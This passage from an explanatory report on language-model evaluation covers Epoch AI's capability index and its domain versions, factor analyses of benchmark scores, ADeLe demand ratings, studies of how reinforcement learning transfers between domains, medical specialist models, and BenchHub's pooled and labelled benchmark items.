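| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of ability.

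The calculation starts from a table of published scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range contain little information about its ability. Software then looks for values of *C*, *D* and *a* that make the predicted scores match the real ones. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. If one model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 can be used to compare their results on the other two.

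The current version produces a range of plausible values for each number. Epoch AI publishes the average as the model's ECI, along with a 90% interval. The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Exam designers apply the same formula to single questions and call it item response theory.

A model's ECI predicts most of its benchmark scores closely. But the index gives each model a single capability score, so a coding specialist and an all-rounder can end up with the same number. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

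### An index for a single domain

Epoch AI also calculates the index separately for mathematics and software engineering to measure such strengths. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the model's capability, using its scores in that domain.

On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a general ECI of 155 should score 62%. If it scores 73% instead, its mathematics index based on this benchmark alone would be 160, because 1/(1 + exp(−0.1 × (160 − 150))) is 0.73. This means it does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. In practice, Epoch AI requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain. Two is still a small number, and Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples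 from the model's benchmark results and recalculating the index.

These indexes can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics or in software. Suppose a new generation of models gains 10 points on the general index, while its score rises from 20% to 80% on a mathematics test and from 40% to 60% on a coding test. The general calculation fits these results by giving the mathematics test a slope of 0.28 and the coding test a slope of 0.08. When Epoch AI uses those slopes to convert the scores back into capability, both increases come out as 10 points, so any difference in pace is lost. A steep slope might mean that mathematical ability grew quickly, or only that the test's questions were all about equally hard, and the scores are consistent with either explanation. The indexes can still reveal a sudden jump by one model, or a family of models that moves from below its general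 level to above it.

Cybersecurity needs a different procedure because the general index contains almost no tests of it. Epoch AI adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, re-estimates every benchmark's difficulty and slope, and calculates the domain index from the new estimates.

### Claude and the second component

According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026), most generations of Anthropic's Claude models scored above their general index in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index.

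The general index includes the mathematics and software benchmarks, so it works somewhat like an average. A model that is above it in one area will usually be below it in another. Claude's lower mathematics index means its mathematics was weak relative to its other results, but a Claude model with a high general index could still beat most other models in mathematics.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern in an earlier principal component analysis, from late 2025. The second component had positive weights for tests in which models operate computers, do simulated office work or play the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights for two tests of visual understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five models with the highest values on this component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4,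 and the five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI.

The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data of the same shape, so judged by size alone it could be noise. That is less likely because it neatly separates two developers' models, even though the analysis had no information about who made each model. The later domain indexes agree with it on mathematics, although they use many of the same benchmark results. Claudiness has too little effect to change the broad order of models, but it matters when choosing between a Claude model and an OpenAI model with about the same general ability.

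### Do several abilities describe models better?

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The factors include understanding long documents, answering questions in specialist domains, and graduate-level reasoning. Two models had clearly different profiles on these factors despite almost equal ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With ratings that close, voters would prefer the higher-rated model in only about 51% of comparisons.

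The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its method. Maimon and colleagues kept every factor that accounted for more variance than a single average task, and checked that the factors together covered 85% of the total. Zhu kept only factors larger than those in random data, which left one. Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the skills are uncorrelated, which splits any general ability across several factors. The scale of the scores also affects how large the main factor appears. In Kearns's data, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance with raw scores, but only 41% after he transformed them to correct for flattening near 0% and 100%. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation raised the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

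A more practical test of an extra ability is whether it helps predict scores left out of the analysis. Zhu left out each of four work-related benchmarks in turn, including GDPval, and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variance in the left-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with simple linear methods, but the single average predicted better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the eight other benchmarks. The results suggest that models differ in more than one way, but they don't point to a separate ability for professional work.

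Ranking models by a single ability can also misplace some of them. In the MMLU analysis, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places when all 56 subjects had to share one ranking of models, compared with a version that let the ranking differ by subject. The two overall rankings still had a rank correlation of 0.938.

In August 2026, researchers extended the ECI from one ability to four. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, which determines how much that ability contributes to the predicted score. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four-ability version was much better than a one-ability version at predicting scores left out of the fitting. Some of that improvement probably comes from the human test-takers in the data. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little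 better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can fit both.

The four axes are also estimated from little data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good at everything as less expert people, and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently.

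The older question-answering axis may reflect the age of the tests more than a distinct ability, because the benchmarks that best define it have no results for models released after mid-2024. None of the index's four axes corresponds to law, medicine or finance, so a user comparing models in one of those fields still needs a test from that field.

### One ability, or many that improve together?

A strong general factor doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability. Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence. As Krakauer notes, Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities, without any general ability.

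Epoch AI describes two possibilities for language models. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce a dominant first component. Even if law and coding scores were unrelated among models from the same year, they would be strongly correlated across five years of models if both rose steeply every year.

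Even after researchers adjust for release date, models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. This may reflect a shared underlying ability, or it may happen because a developer with more money can do more of every kind of work in the same year. Epoch AI calls the second possibility the "contingent world" and sees slight evidence for it in "Claudiness", the uneven pattern of strengths in Claude models. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics.

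A better test would be to give models an unusual task that developers haven't trained for and check whether the scores follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this when they adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models. The models' average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. But for one of the tests, visual pattern puzzles presented as images, the correlation was only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. Outsiders also don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

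## Why is a model better in some domains than in others?

Domains require different mixes of knowledge and reasoning, and developers train their models on different material. Language and the software around a model also affect its performance. The best evidence comes from small open-weight models, because outsiders can retrain them and see what changes. For the leading closed models, outsiders have to infer the causes.

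### What the items demand

A medical question may require arithmetic, careful reading and knowledge of drugs, and a model that lacks any one of these can fail it. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is a method for telling these causes apart. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics, each rating one demand of an item from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

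To profile a model, the researchers run it on these items and look at one demand at a time. For knowledge of natural science, they keep the items on which no other demand is rated higher, and plot the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of these items correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding many more level-5 items would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

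Among the 15 models in the study, knowledge abilities mostly increased with model size. Models trained in step-by-step reasoning were better at logic and mathematics. More surprisingly, they were also better at working out what other people believe, though only about 300 items tested this ability. A small reasoning model could therefore beat a larger ordinary model on logic but lose to it on history. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison suggests causes but does not prove them.

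ADeLe can also predict whether a model will solve a new item. The researchers train a separate statistical predictor for each language model, using the item ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They score each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen solved item a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones.

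Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, puts prediction accuracy at about 88%. That figure appears to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which was 0.88. AUROC does not measure the share of predictions that are correct. GPT-4o solved 71% of the items, so always predicting success would already be right 71% of the time.

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis, which tends to find between one and three abilities in benchmark scores, misses many. It can't detect an ability that all models of a generation have or all lack, because scores don't vary with it. This is a fair point, but predicting success doesn't seem to require 18 abilities, because six of the ratings predict it about as well as all 18. The current version of ADeLe is also too coarse for comparing professions. It puts medicine, law, education and business on one scale of applied knowledge, so a profile can't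 show that a model knows more medicine than law.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. The problems are usually in mathematics and code because software can check those answers easily.

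In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning in one domain helps a model in others. They took 3,000 problems from each of six domains and trained separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on each domain. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training problems came from other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved little without practice on the same kind of problem. The pattern was similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that pretraining text contains far more mathematics, code and science than grid puzzles, so reinforcement learning in any domain brings out skills the model already has in those three subjects.

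Removing the easier mathematics problems from the training data raised the smaller model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.8% to 21.7%. But it lowered the model's score on an easy coding test from 82.3% to 73.1%.

They then trained a larger model, Guru-32B, on 92,000 problems from all six domains. Another group trained Open-Reasoner-Zero from the same base model, but mainly on mathematics.

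| Test | Guru-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 34.9% | 47.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.3% | 22.0% |
| Questions about tables (HiTab) | 82.0% | 63.3% |
| Logic grids (Zebra Puzzle) | 45.2% | 0.5% |

The two models' ranking reverses between domains even though their pretraining was identical. Their later training differed in more than subject matter, but the largest gaps are on the kinds of task in Guru's training set, which included logic grids and HiTab questions.

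Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone and found gains in many other fields. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems from the same collection. Each cell shows the score in per cent before and after training.

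| Test | Qwen3-14B (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) | Gemma-3-12B (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
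| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Coding and science scores rose along with mathematics scores in Qwen, but changed little or fell slightly in Gemma. Healthcare scores barely changed in any of the three runs, perhaps because those exams mostly test facts that a model wouldn't learn from mathematics problems.

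Such studies can easily overstate transfer, as the planning result shows. The same Qwen base model scored 10.7% before training in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3% in the other, and about 66% after training in both. Most of the 55-point gain in Huan and colleagues' study therefore probably comes from how they ran the test, or from the base model's failure to answer in the expected format.

Both groups also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, in this case from a larger Qwen model. In the 2025 study, this raised the AIME score to 52.0%, nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but coding fell to 21.9% and instruction-following to 42.3%. Some of the losses in other domains also look like formatting failures. In the 2026 study, the fine-tuned versions of both models scored 0.0% on a test of whether a statement contains made-up information,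 although a model that had only become worse at this would still get some answers right by guessing.

#### Which subjects gain from which

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of how training in one domain affects performance in each of the others. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The table shows the gain in percentage points on each test.

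| Training subject | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but only logic training came close to solving the logic test. The science scores call for caution because the model started at about 10% on a test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6%, which is still below guessing, so the whole gain could come from learning to state an answer properly.

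The order in which a model learns subjects also matters. A copy that learned mathematics first and science second scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. With the order reversed, the scores were 77.8% and 25.4%. Two developers with the same data could therefore end up with models that have quite different strengths.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found less transfer. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason step by step. Training it on 40,000 mathematics problems raised its mathematics score by 3.1 points but lowered its combined score on the other tests by 1.8 points. Code scores improved, but scores fell on a group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Training on non-mathematical knowledge questions improved mathematics scores but, surprisingly, lowered scores on that same group.

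The models' different starting points may explain much of the disagreement. Practice in almost any subject can teach a raw base model to reason at length and finish with a usable answer, and it has a lot to gain from learning both. A model that already does both benefits only from whatever else it learns from the new problems.

#### How practice in one subject can hurt another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model uses. In their idealised account, training keeps the strategies that work on the most relevant training problems and drops the rest, while the surviving strategies stay in the same ratio to one another. Suppose a model facing a coding problem uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only B works. If mathematics training favours A and B equally, C disappears and the success rate rises from 30% to 30/80,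 or 37.5%. If it favours A and C, the success rate falls to zero, although the model still has the knowledge needed to carry out B.

One study compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after mathematics training, with 16 attempts per question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory would suggest. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Those strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new, and 16 attempts are too few to tell.

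### Models built for one profession

Developers also adapt general models to a single field by training them further on its texts and questions. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 13 medical models of up to 8 billion parameters with the general models they came from, using eight medical tests. Twelve of the medical models averaged higher scores than the general models they came from, and the thirteenth seems to have had faulty weights. The best, BioMed-R1-8B, averaged 61.3%, compared with 51.5% for the Llama 3.1 model it was built on.

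Qwen3-8B, a newer general model without medical adaptation, averaged 66.0%, more than any of the medical models. Even a Qwen3 model half its size averaged 62.5%. Among these models, choosing a better general model would have raised the average score more than choosing a specialised one, although BioMed-R1 led Qwen3-8B on rare diseases by 83.5% to 77.8%.

Part of the general models' lead comes from one Chinese-language test. Without it, the averages are 65.9% for Qwen3-8B, 64.2% for BioMed-R1 and 63.2% for the smaller Qwen3 model, so BioMed-R1 moves up to second place.

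Specialisation can also help on one kind of medical test and hurt on another. UltraMedical, an adapted version of Llama 3.1, beat the original on all eight tests, with its largest lead on questions from the US medical licensing exam (69.8% to 51.8%). But *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical did worse than the original on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms.

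Evidence from finance is weaker. Among 18 public models that Hu and colleagues tested, the two with finance training scored 3.8 and 3.6 points below their starting models on finance questions. The test setup may partly explain this. One of those starting models, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, but 77.6% on the same benchmark in the medical comparison above. None of the 18 models specialised in law, so the results don't show whether legal training helps.

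### Language, reference material and software

Medical training in one language doesn't reliably carry over to another. Six of the seven medical models built on Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3.1 on the Chinese test. AlphaMed-8B scored 29.4% on it, compared with 42.5% for Llama 3.1, although its average over all eight tests was 7.5 points higher. The Chinese test also reflects local clinical practice, so the drop could be due to language, medical culture or both.

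Training in the target language can help. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that further pretraining on German medical text greatly improved 7-billion-parameter models on German medical tests. Adapting a Qwen2.5 model made it win about 3.5 times as many comparisons against a much larger general model. But the adapted models became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

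Giving a model reference material can replace some domain-specific training, depending on the task. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 4B with its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on exam questions. MedGemma scored 6.8 points higher. Adding retrieved medical passages to the prompt, though, did not significantly improve either model's score.

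*MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusion of a review that combines several medical studies. MedGemma did better than Gemma when both worked from memory, but experts and LLM judges found no significant difference once both models had the source material. The source studies contain most of what a model needs to write the conclusion. Source material may help less with exam questions, because a passage about a related question may not contain the answer.

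Other software can make up for other weaknesses. For example, a calculator helps a model that knows the right medical formula but miscalculates the dose. The hosting company can also affect scores. Kimi K3's legal scores differed by 15 points between two hosts. A domain score therefore describes a model together with its software and hosting.

### A deep or a contingent world?

These experiments are relevant to Epoch AI's question of whether scores rise together because of one underlying ability (the "deep" world) or because developers fund work on many separate skills at once (the "contingent" world). AI history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

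If every subject in the experiment by Yang and colleagues were purely deep, training on any of them would have raised all four scores, and if every subject were purely contingent, each would have gained only from its own problems. In their results, mathematics looks deep, while logic and puzzles look largely contingent.

The improvement in mathematics after logic practice is weaker evidence than it seems that general reasoning carries over between domains. If pretraining had already taught the model mathematics, logic practice may only have made that skill easier to use. Similarly, Qwen3-8B's lead over the medical models may come from better general reasoning or from more medical text in pretraining.

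For skills that pretraining covers thinly, the evidence favours the view that a model's strengths are contingent on what its developers train it to do, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Scale doesn't obviously change this, since Hu and colleagues found that gains inside the trained domain grew more with model size than gains outside it. However, developers can train several skills together without much conflict. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of mathematics, science and logic problems, it scored 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, compared with 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1% for copies trained on one subject each.

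A sharper test would use a task that no pretraining text could contain, such as applying newly invented accounting rules that are printed in every question. Researchers would train models of several sizes on other subjects and check whether scores on the new task rose too. A control group would practise only the answer format, to separate out the effect of format practice, which inflated several of the gains above. Steady improvement beyond the control group would support the deep view, especially if it grew with model size. If scores stayed flat until the models practised the new rules, that would support the contingent view.

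## How does BenchHub build domain test sets from existing benchmarks?

If models have different strengths in different domains, a user who wants a model for one field needs a test made up of items that match that field. To make such tests possible, BenchHub splits 54 existing benchmarks into 839,000 separate items, labels them and pools them. A user can then select, for example, all the English law items that require reasoning, whichever benchmarks they came from. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025, current version October 2026) describes the method and uses it to compare 15 open-weight models.

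In May 2025 the pool held 303,000 items from 38 benchmarks. It had reached its present size by that year's NeurIPS conference, according to the conference's listing of *BenchHub*. Nearly all of the growth came from four tool-use benchmarks (92,731 items) and 13 datasets (444,402 items) that extended the pool from English and Korean to ten languages.

The total number of items is a poor measure of how much the pool covers, because a few huge datasets dominate it. Eli5-indo, an Indonesian question-and-answer dataset, makes up 29% of all items. ToolBench, which tests whether a model calls the right software services, and BBQ, which tests for social bias, together make up over half of the English items.

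### Six labels

| Label | What it records | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The benchmark's general purpose, such as mathematical reasoning or code generation | Whole benchmark |
| Answer format | Yes/no, multiple choice, short answer, long answer, or a comparison of two answers | Whole benchmark |
| Tool use | Whether the model needs outside tools, such as a web browser or calculator | Whole benchmark |
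| Subject | One or more fields of knowledge | Each item |
| Skill | Knowledge, reasoning or value judgment | Each item |
| Cultural specificity | "Local" if the item concerns a particular culture, otherwise "General" | Each item |

The subject label comes closest to what "domain" means here. There are 64 subjects in six broad groups: science, technology, humanities and social science, art and sports, culture, and social intelligence. The researchers based the list on the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books, and on two Korean classifications of knowledge.

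As a result, the subjects follow academic fields more than professions. Law, economics and education have their own labels, but medicine comes under "biomedical engineering" in the technology group, and accounting and finance have no label.

### One question through the pipeline

BenchHub illustrates its labels with a question about a six-year-old boy who eats kimbap, a Korean rice roll, at kindergarten. He and three other children then develop vomiting and diarrhoea, and the model must name the likely cause. The stored answer is a bacterial infection such as *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. A question like this would enter the pool in four steps.

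1. Reformatting. Every benchmark stores its items differently. Software, with help from a language model such as GPT-4o, finds the question and the answer in the source file and copies them into BenchHub's standard fields.
2. Metadata. A language model reads the benchmark's documentation and fills in the three labels that apply to the whole benchmark. For a benchmark of questions like this one, the format would be short answer, with no tools needed.
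3. Classification. A smaller model, BenchHub-Cat-7B, assigns the three labels that apply to the single item. In the example these are biology, knowledge and Korea. BenchHub then replaces the country with "Local".
4. Merging. The item joins the pool, along with the name of its source benchmark, so that users can credit the source and check its licence.

The classifier, BenchHub-Cat-7B, is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The researchers didn't have enough labelled items to cover every subject, so they gave GPT-4o a combination of labels and asked it to imagine a matching question and describe why it fits. They then trained the classifier to recover the labels from the description. This method provides examples of even the rarest label combinations, but a description that GPT-4o wrote to fit a label is probably easier to classify than a real exam question.

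The kimbap example also shows that labels can mislead. A hospital that filters for biomedical engineering would miss this question, although it is plainly medical. The "Local" label is doubtful too, because the causes of food poisoning are the same everywhere. BenchHub instructs its classifier to judge an item by the knowledge it requires, so a problem about counting apples is classified as mathematics rather than food. By that rule, the kimbap question should be "General".

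### How accurate the labels are

People check and correct the automatic output of the first two steps, which agrees with human judgment in 100% and 96.4% of cases, respectively, before correction. They don't routinely check the item labels in the same way. On 307 items from benchmarks that already had suitable labels, the classifier was right 87.1% of the time on subject, 96.7% on skill and 98.6% on cultural specificity.

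The subject test is lenient because the classifier may assign several subjects, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if any of them matched the source's own subject. In a stricter test, an annotator checked items with at least two subjects for both wrong and missing labels. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, was 0.835 for the six broad groups and 0.754 for the 64 subjects. The 64-subject score is more relevant to a law or economics test, though items with several subjects are harder to classify than average. A separate classifier for all ten languages averaged 77.5% on a benchmark outside its training data, but scored 65.3% in Swahili.

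To find out whether these errors affect model rankings, the researchers mislabelled some items on purpose. In their original test, errors in up to 1.5% of items made a negligible difference, but this was not very reassuring because the classifier gets about 13% of subjects wrong. A newer test covers error rates of up to 30%, using both random errors and errors that imitate the classifier's typical mistakes. With 15% of labels wrong, the rankings within each subject group still had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the original rankings.

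For 15 models, a correlation of 0.98 is equivalent to five or six swaps between adjacent models in the ranking. Labelling errors therefore leave the broad order intact, but they can decide which of two close models comes first. The original rankings already contain the classifier's mistakes, so the test measures the effect of adding errors, not of removing them.

### What existing benchmarks contain

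With the labels, researchers can compare a benchmark's contents with its description. One researcher read each English benchmark's documentation and listed the subjects it was said to cover. A second repeated the exercise and agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks. According to the item labels, 65.1% of English items fall outside their benchmark's stated subjects. For instance, Natural Questions, a general question-answering set, has items about Indian currency and a Chinese spice powder that could go into a test of cultural knowledge.

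Labelling errors probably inflate the 65.1% figure slightly. Adding random errors to 5% of the labels raised it to 66.1%, so removing the classifier's existing errors might lower it by a few points. A bigger concern is that the figure is a share of items, so two huge datasets, ToolBench and BBQ, can influence it more than all the other English benchmarks together.

When BenchHub labels an item with a subject that the source benchmark doesn't advertise, the item also may not be useful for testing that subject. For example, BenchHub labels ToolBench's items about past basketball team rosters as art and sports. But ToolBench scores whether the model calls the right tool, so these items measure little of what the model knows about basketball.

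Benchmarks with the same purpose can differ widely in composition. MMLU, Chatbot Arena and MixEval (a mixture of items from older benchmarks) are all used to test general ability. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena's questions but more than half of MMLU and MixEval. Fewer than 0.3% of MixEval's items require a value judgment.

The difference between languages is even larger. English MMLU leans towards humanities and social science, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart, KMMLU, is science and technology. Science and humanities have nearly equal shares of KMMLU, which implies that technology alone makes up about half or more. If a model scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU, the reason may be weak Korean, weak engineering or both. KMMLU's questions come from existing Korean exams rather than translations of MMLU, so the two scores don't measure the same knowledge in different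 languages.

These comparisons hold up well against labelling errors. Even with 30% of labels wrong, the largest subject group stayed the same in all seven benchmarks examined.

### Rankings of 15 open-weight models

BenchHub tested 15 models on 32,954 English and 21,541 Korean items, taking at most 150 items per subject and answer format so that the largest datasets would not dominate the results. The models came from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, and had 4 to 80 billion parameters. Software scored the yes/no, multiple-choice and short answers, and an LLM judge gave long answers 0, 0.5 or 1.

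In English, the median gap between a model's best and worst rank across the six subject groups was five places. The table shows the ranks of five models, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Art and sports | Culture | Humanities and social science | Science | Social intelligence | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
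| Llama-3-70B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Rankings change between groups mostly among the mid-ranked models. Qwen3-Next-80B is first or second in all six groups, and the two weakest models are 14th and 15th in each.

The median gap was smaller for skill (three places) and for cultural specificity (two places). This doesn't show that subject affects rankings more, because gaps tend to be larger when there are more categories, and there are six subject groups, three skills and only two cultural labels. If 15 equally able models were ranked at random in each category, the average gaps would be about 11, 7.5 and 5 places, a similar proportional decrease.

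When the subject changes from science to art and sports, 31 of 105 model pairs (29.5%) change order, the highest share for any two subject groups. Based on the published accuracies, the average across all 15 combinations of groups is about 16%, and the share between humanities and social intelligence is 7%.

#### How much could be chance

Some of the 31 reversals depend on small gaps. For example, Llama-3-70B beats Mistral-Small-3.2 by 1.0 point in science and loses to it by 7.0 points in art and sports, so the science result could easily reverse on new items. If a subject group has 1,000 items and two models differ on a quarter of them, the margin of error for the gap is about 3 points. In 15 of the 31 reversed pairs, each model leads by at least that much in its better subject. Qwen3-14B, for instance, beats Mistral-Small-3.2 by 7.6 points in science and trails it by 15.3 points in art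 and sports.

Labelling errors are unlikely to have created the reversals. When the researchers mislabelled 30% of the items, the share of reversed pairs fell to between 15.6% and 18.8%, because moving items between subjects at random makes the subject groups more alike. The classifier's mistakes therefore probably make the differences between subjects look smaller than they are.

The researchers also compared pairs of models whose overall scores were within 5 points of each other. The median overall gap in these pairs was 1.24 points, but the median was 4.70 points when they averaged the absolute gaps in the six subject groups. The average of absolute gaps would be larger even if the models had no special strengths, because a lead in one subject can't cancel a deficit in another. But with 1,000 items per group, chance alone would produce an average of only about 1.3 points.

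Results for single subjects can be much less reliable. The English sculpture scores are all multiples of one fourteenth, so they seem to be based on just 14 items.

#### Format failures that look like weak subjects

Sampling error doesn't explain the strangest results. On English coding items, Qwen3 models get worse as they get larger:

| Model | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.0% |
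| Qwen3-14B | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.8% |

The larger models are more likely to have given their answers in a form that the scoring software didn't recognise than to know less about programming. Larger versions of a model rarely know less about it, and the same four models improve with size in science.

This happened in Korean, where the software at first found no usable answer in 98% of Gemma-3-4B's responses, even though the researchers had told every model to put its final answer in a marked box. After they improved the software, that figure fell to about 1%. The correction hardly changed the overall ranking, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the earlier one, but it made a big difference for Gemma-3-4B.

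BenchHub's subject groups draw on benchmarks with different answer formats, so users should compare subjects within a single format and read a sample of the answers marked wrong.

### Four ways to draw 1,000 items

To isolate the effect of composition, BenchHub draws 100 sets of 1,000 items from the same pool with each of four sampling methods and averages the scores. Random sampling keeps the pool's subject mix, stratified sampling gives the six subject groups equal shares, and the last two methods copy the subject mixes of Chatbot Arena and MixEval, respectively.

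| Model | Random | Stratified | Chatbot Arena mix | MixEval mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.4% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6% | 69.3% | 74.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.3% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.4% | 63.8% | 66.8% | 66.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 67.3% | 64.0% | 67.8% | 65.3% |

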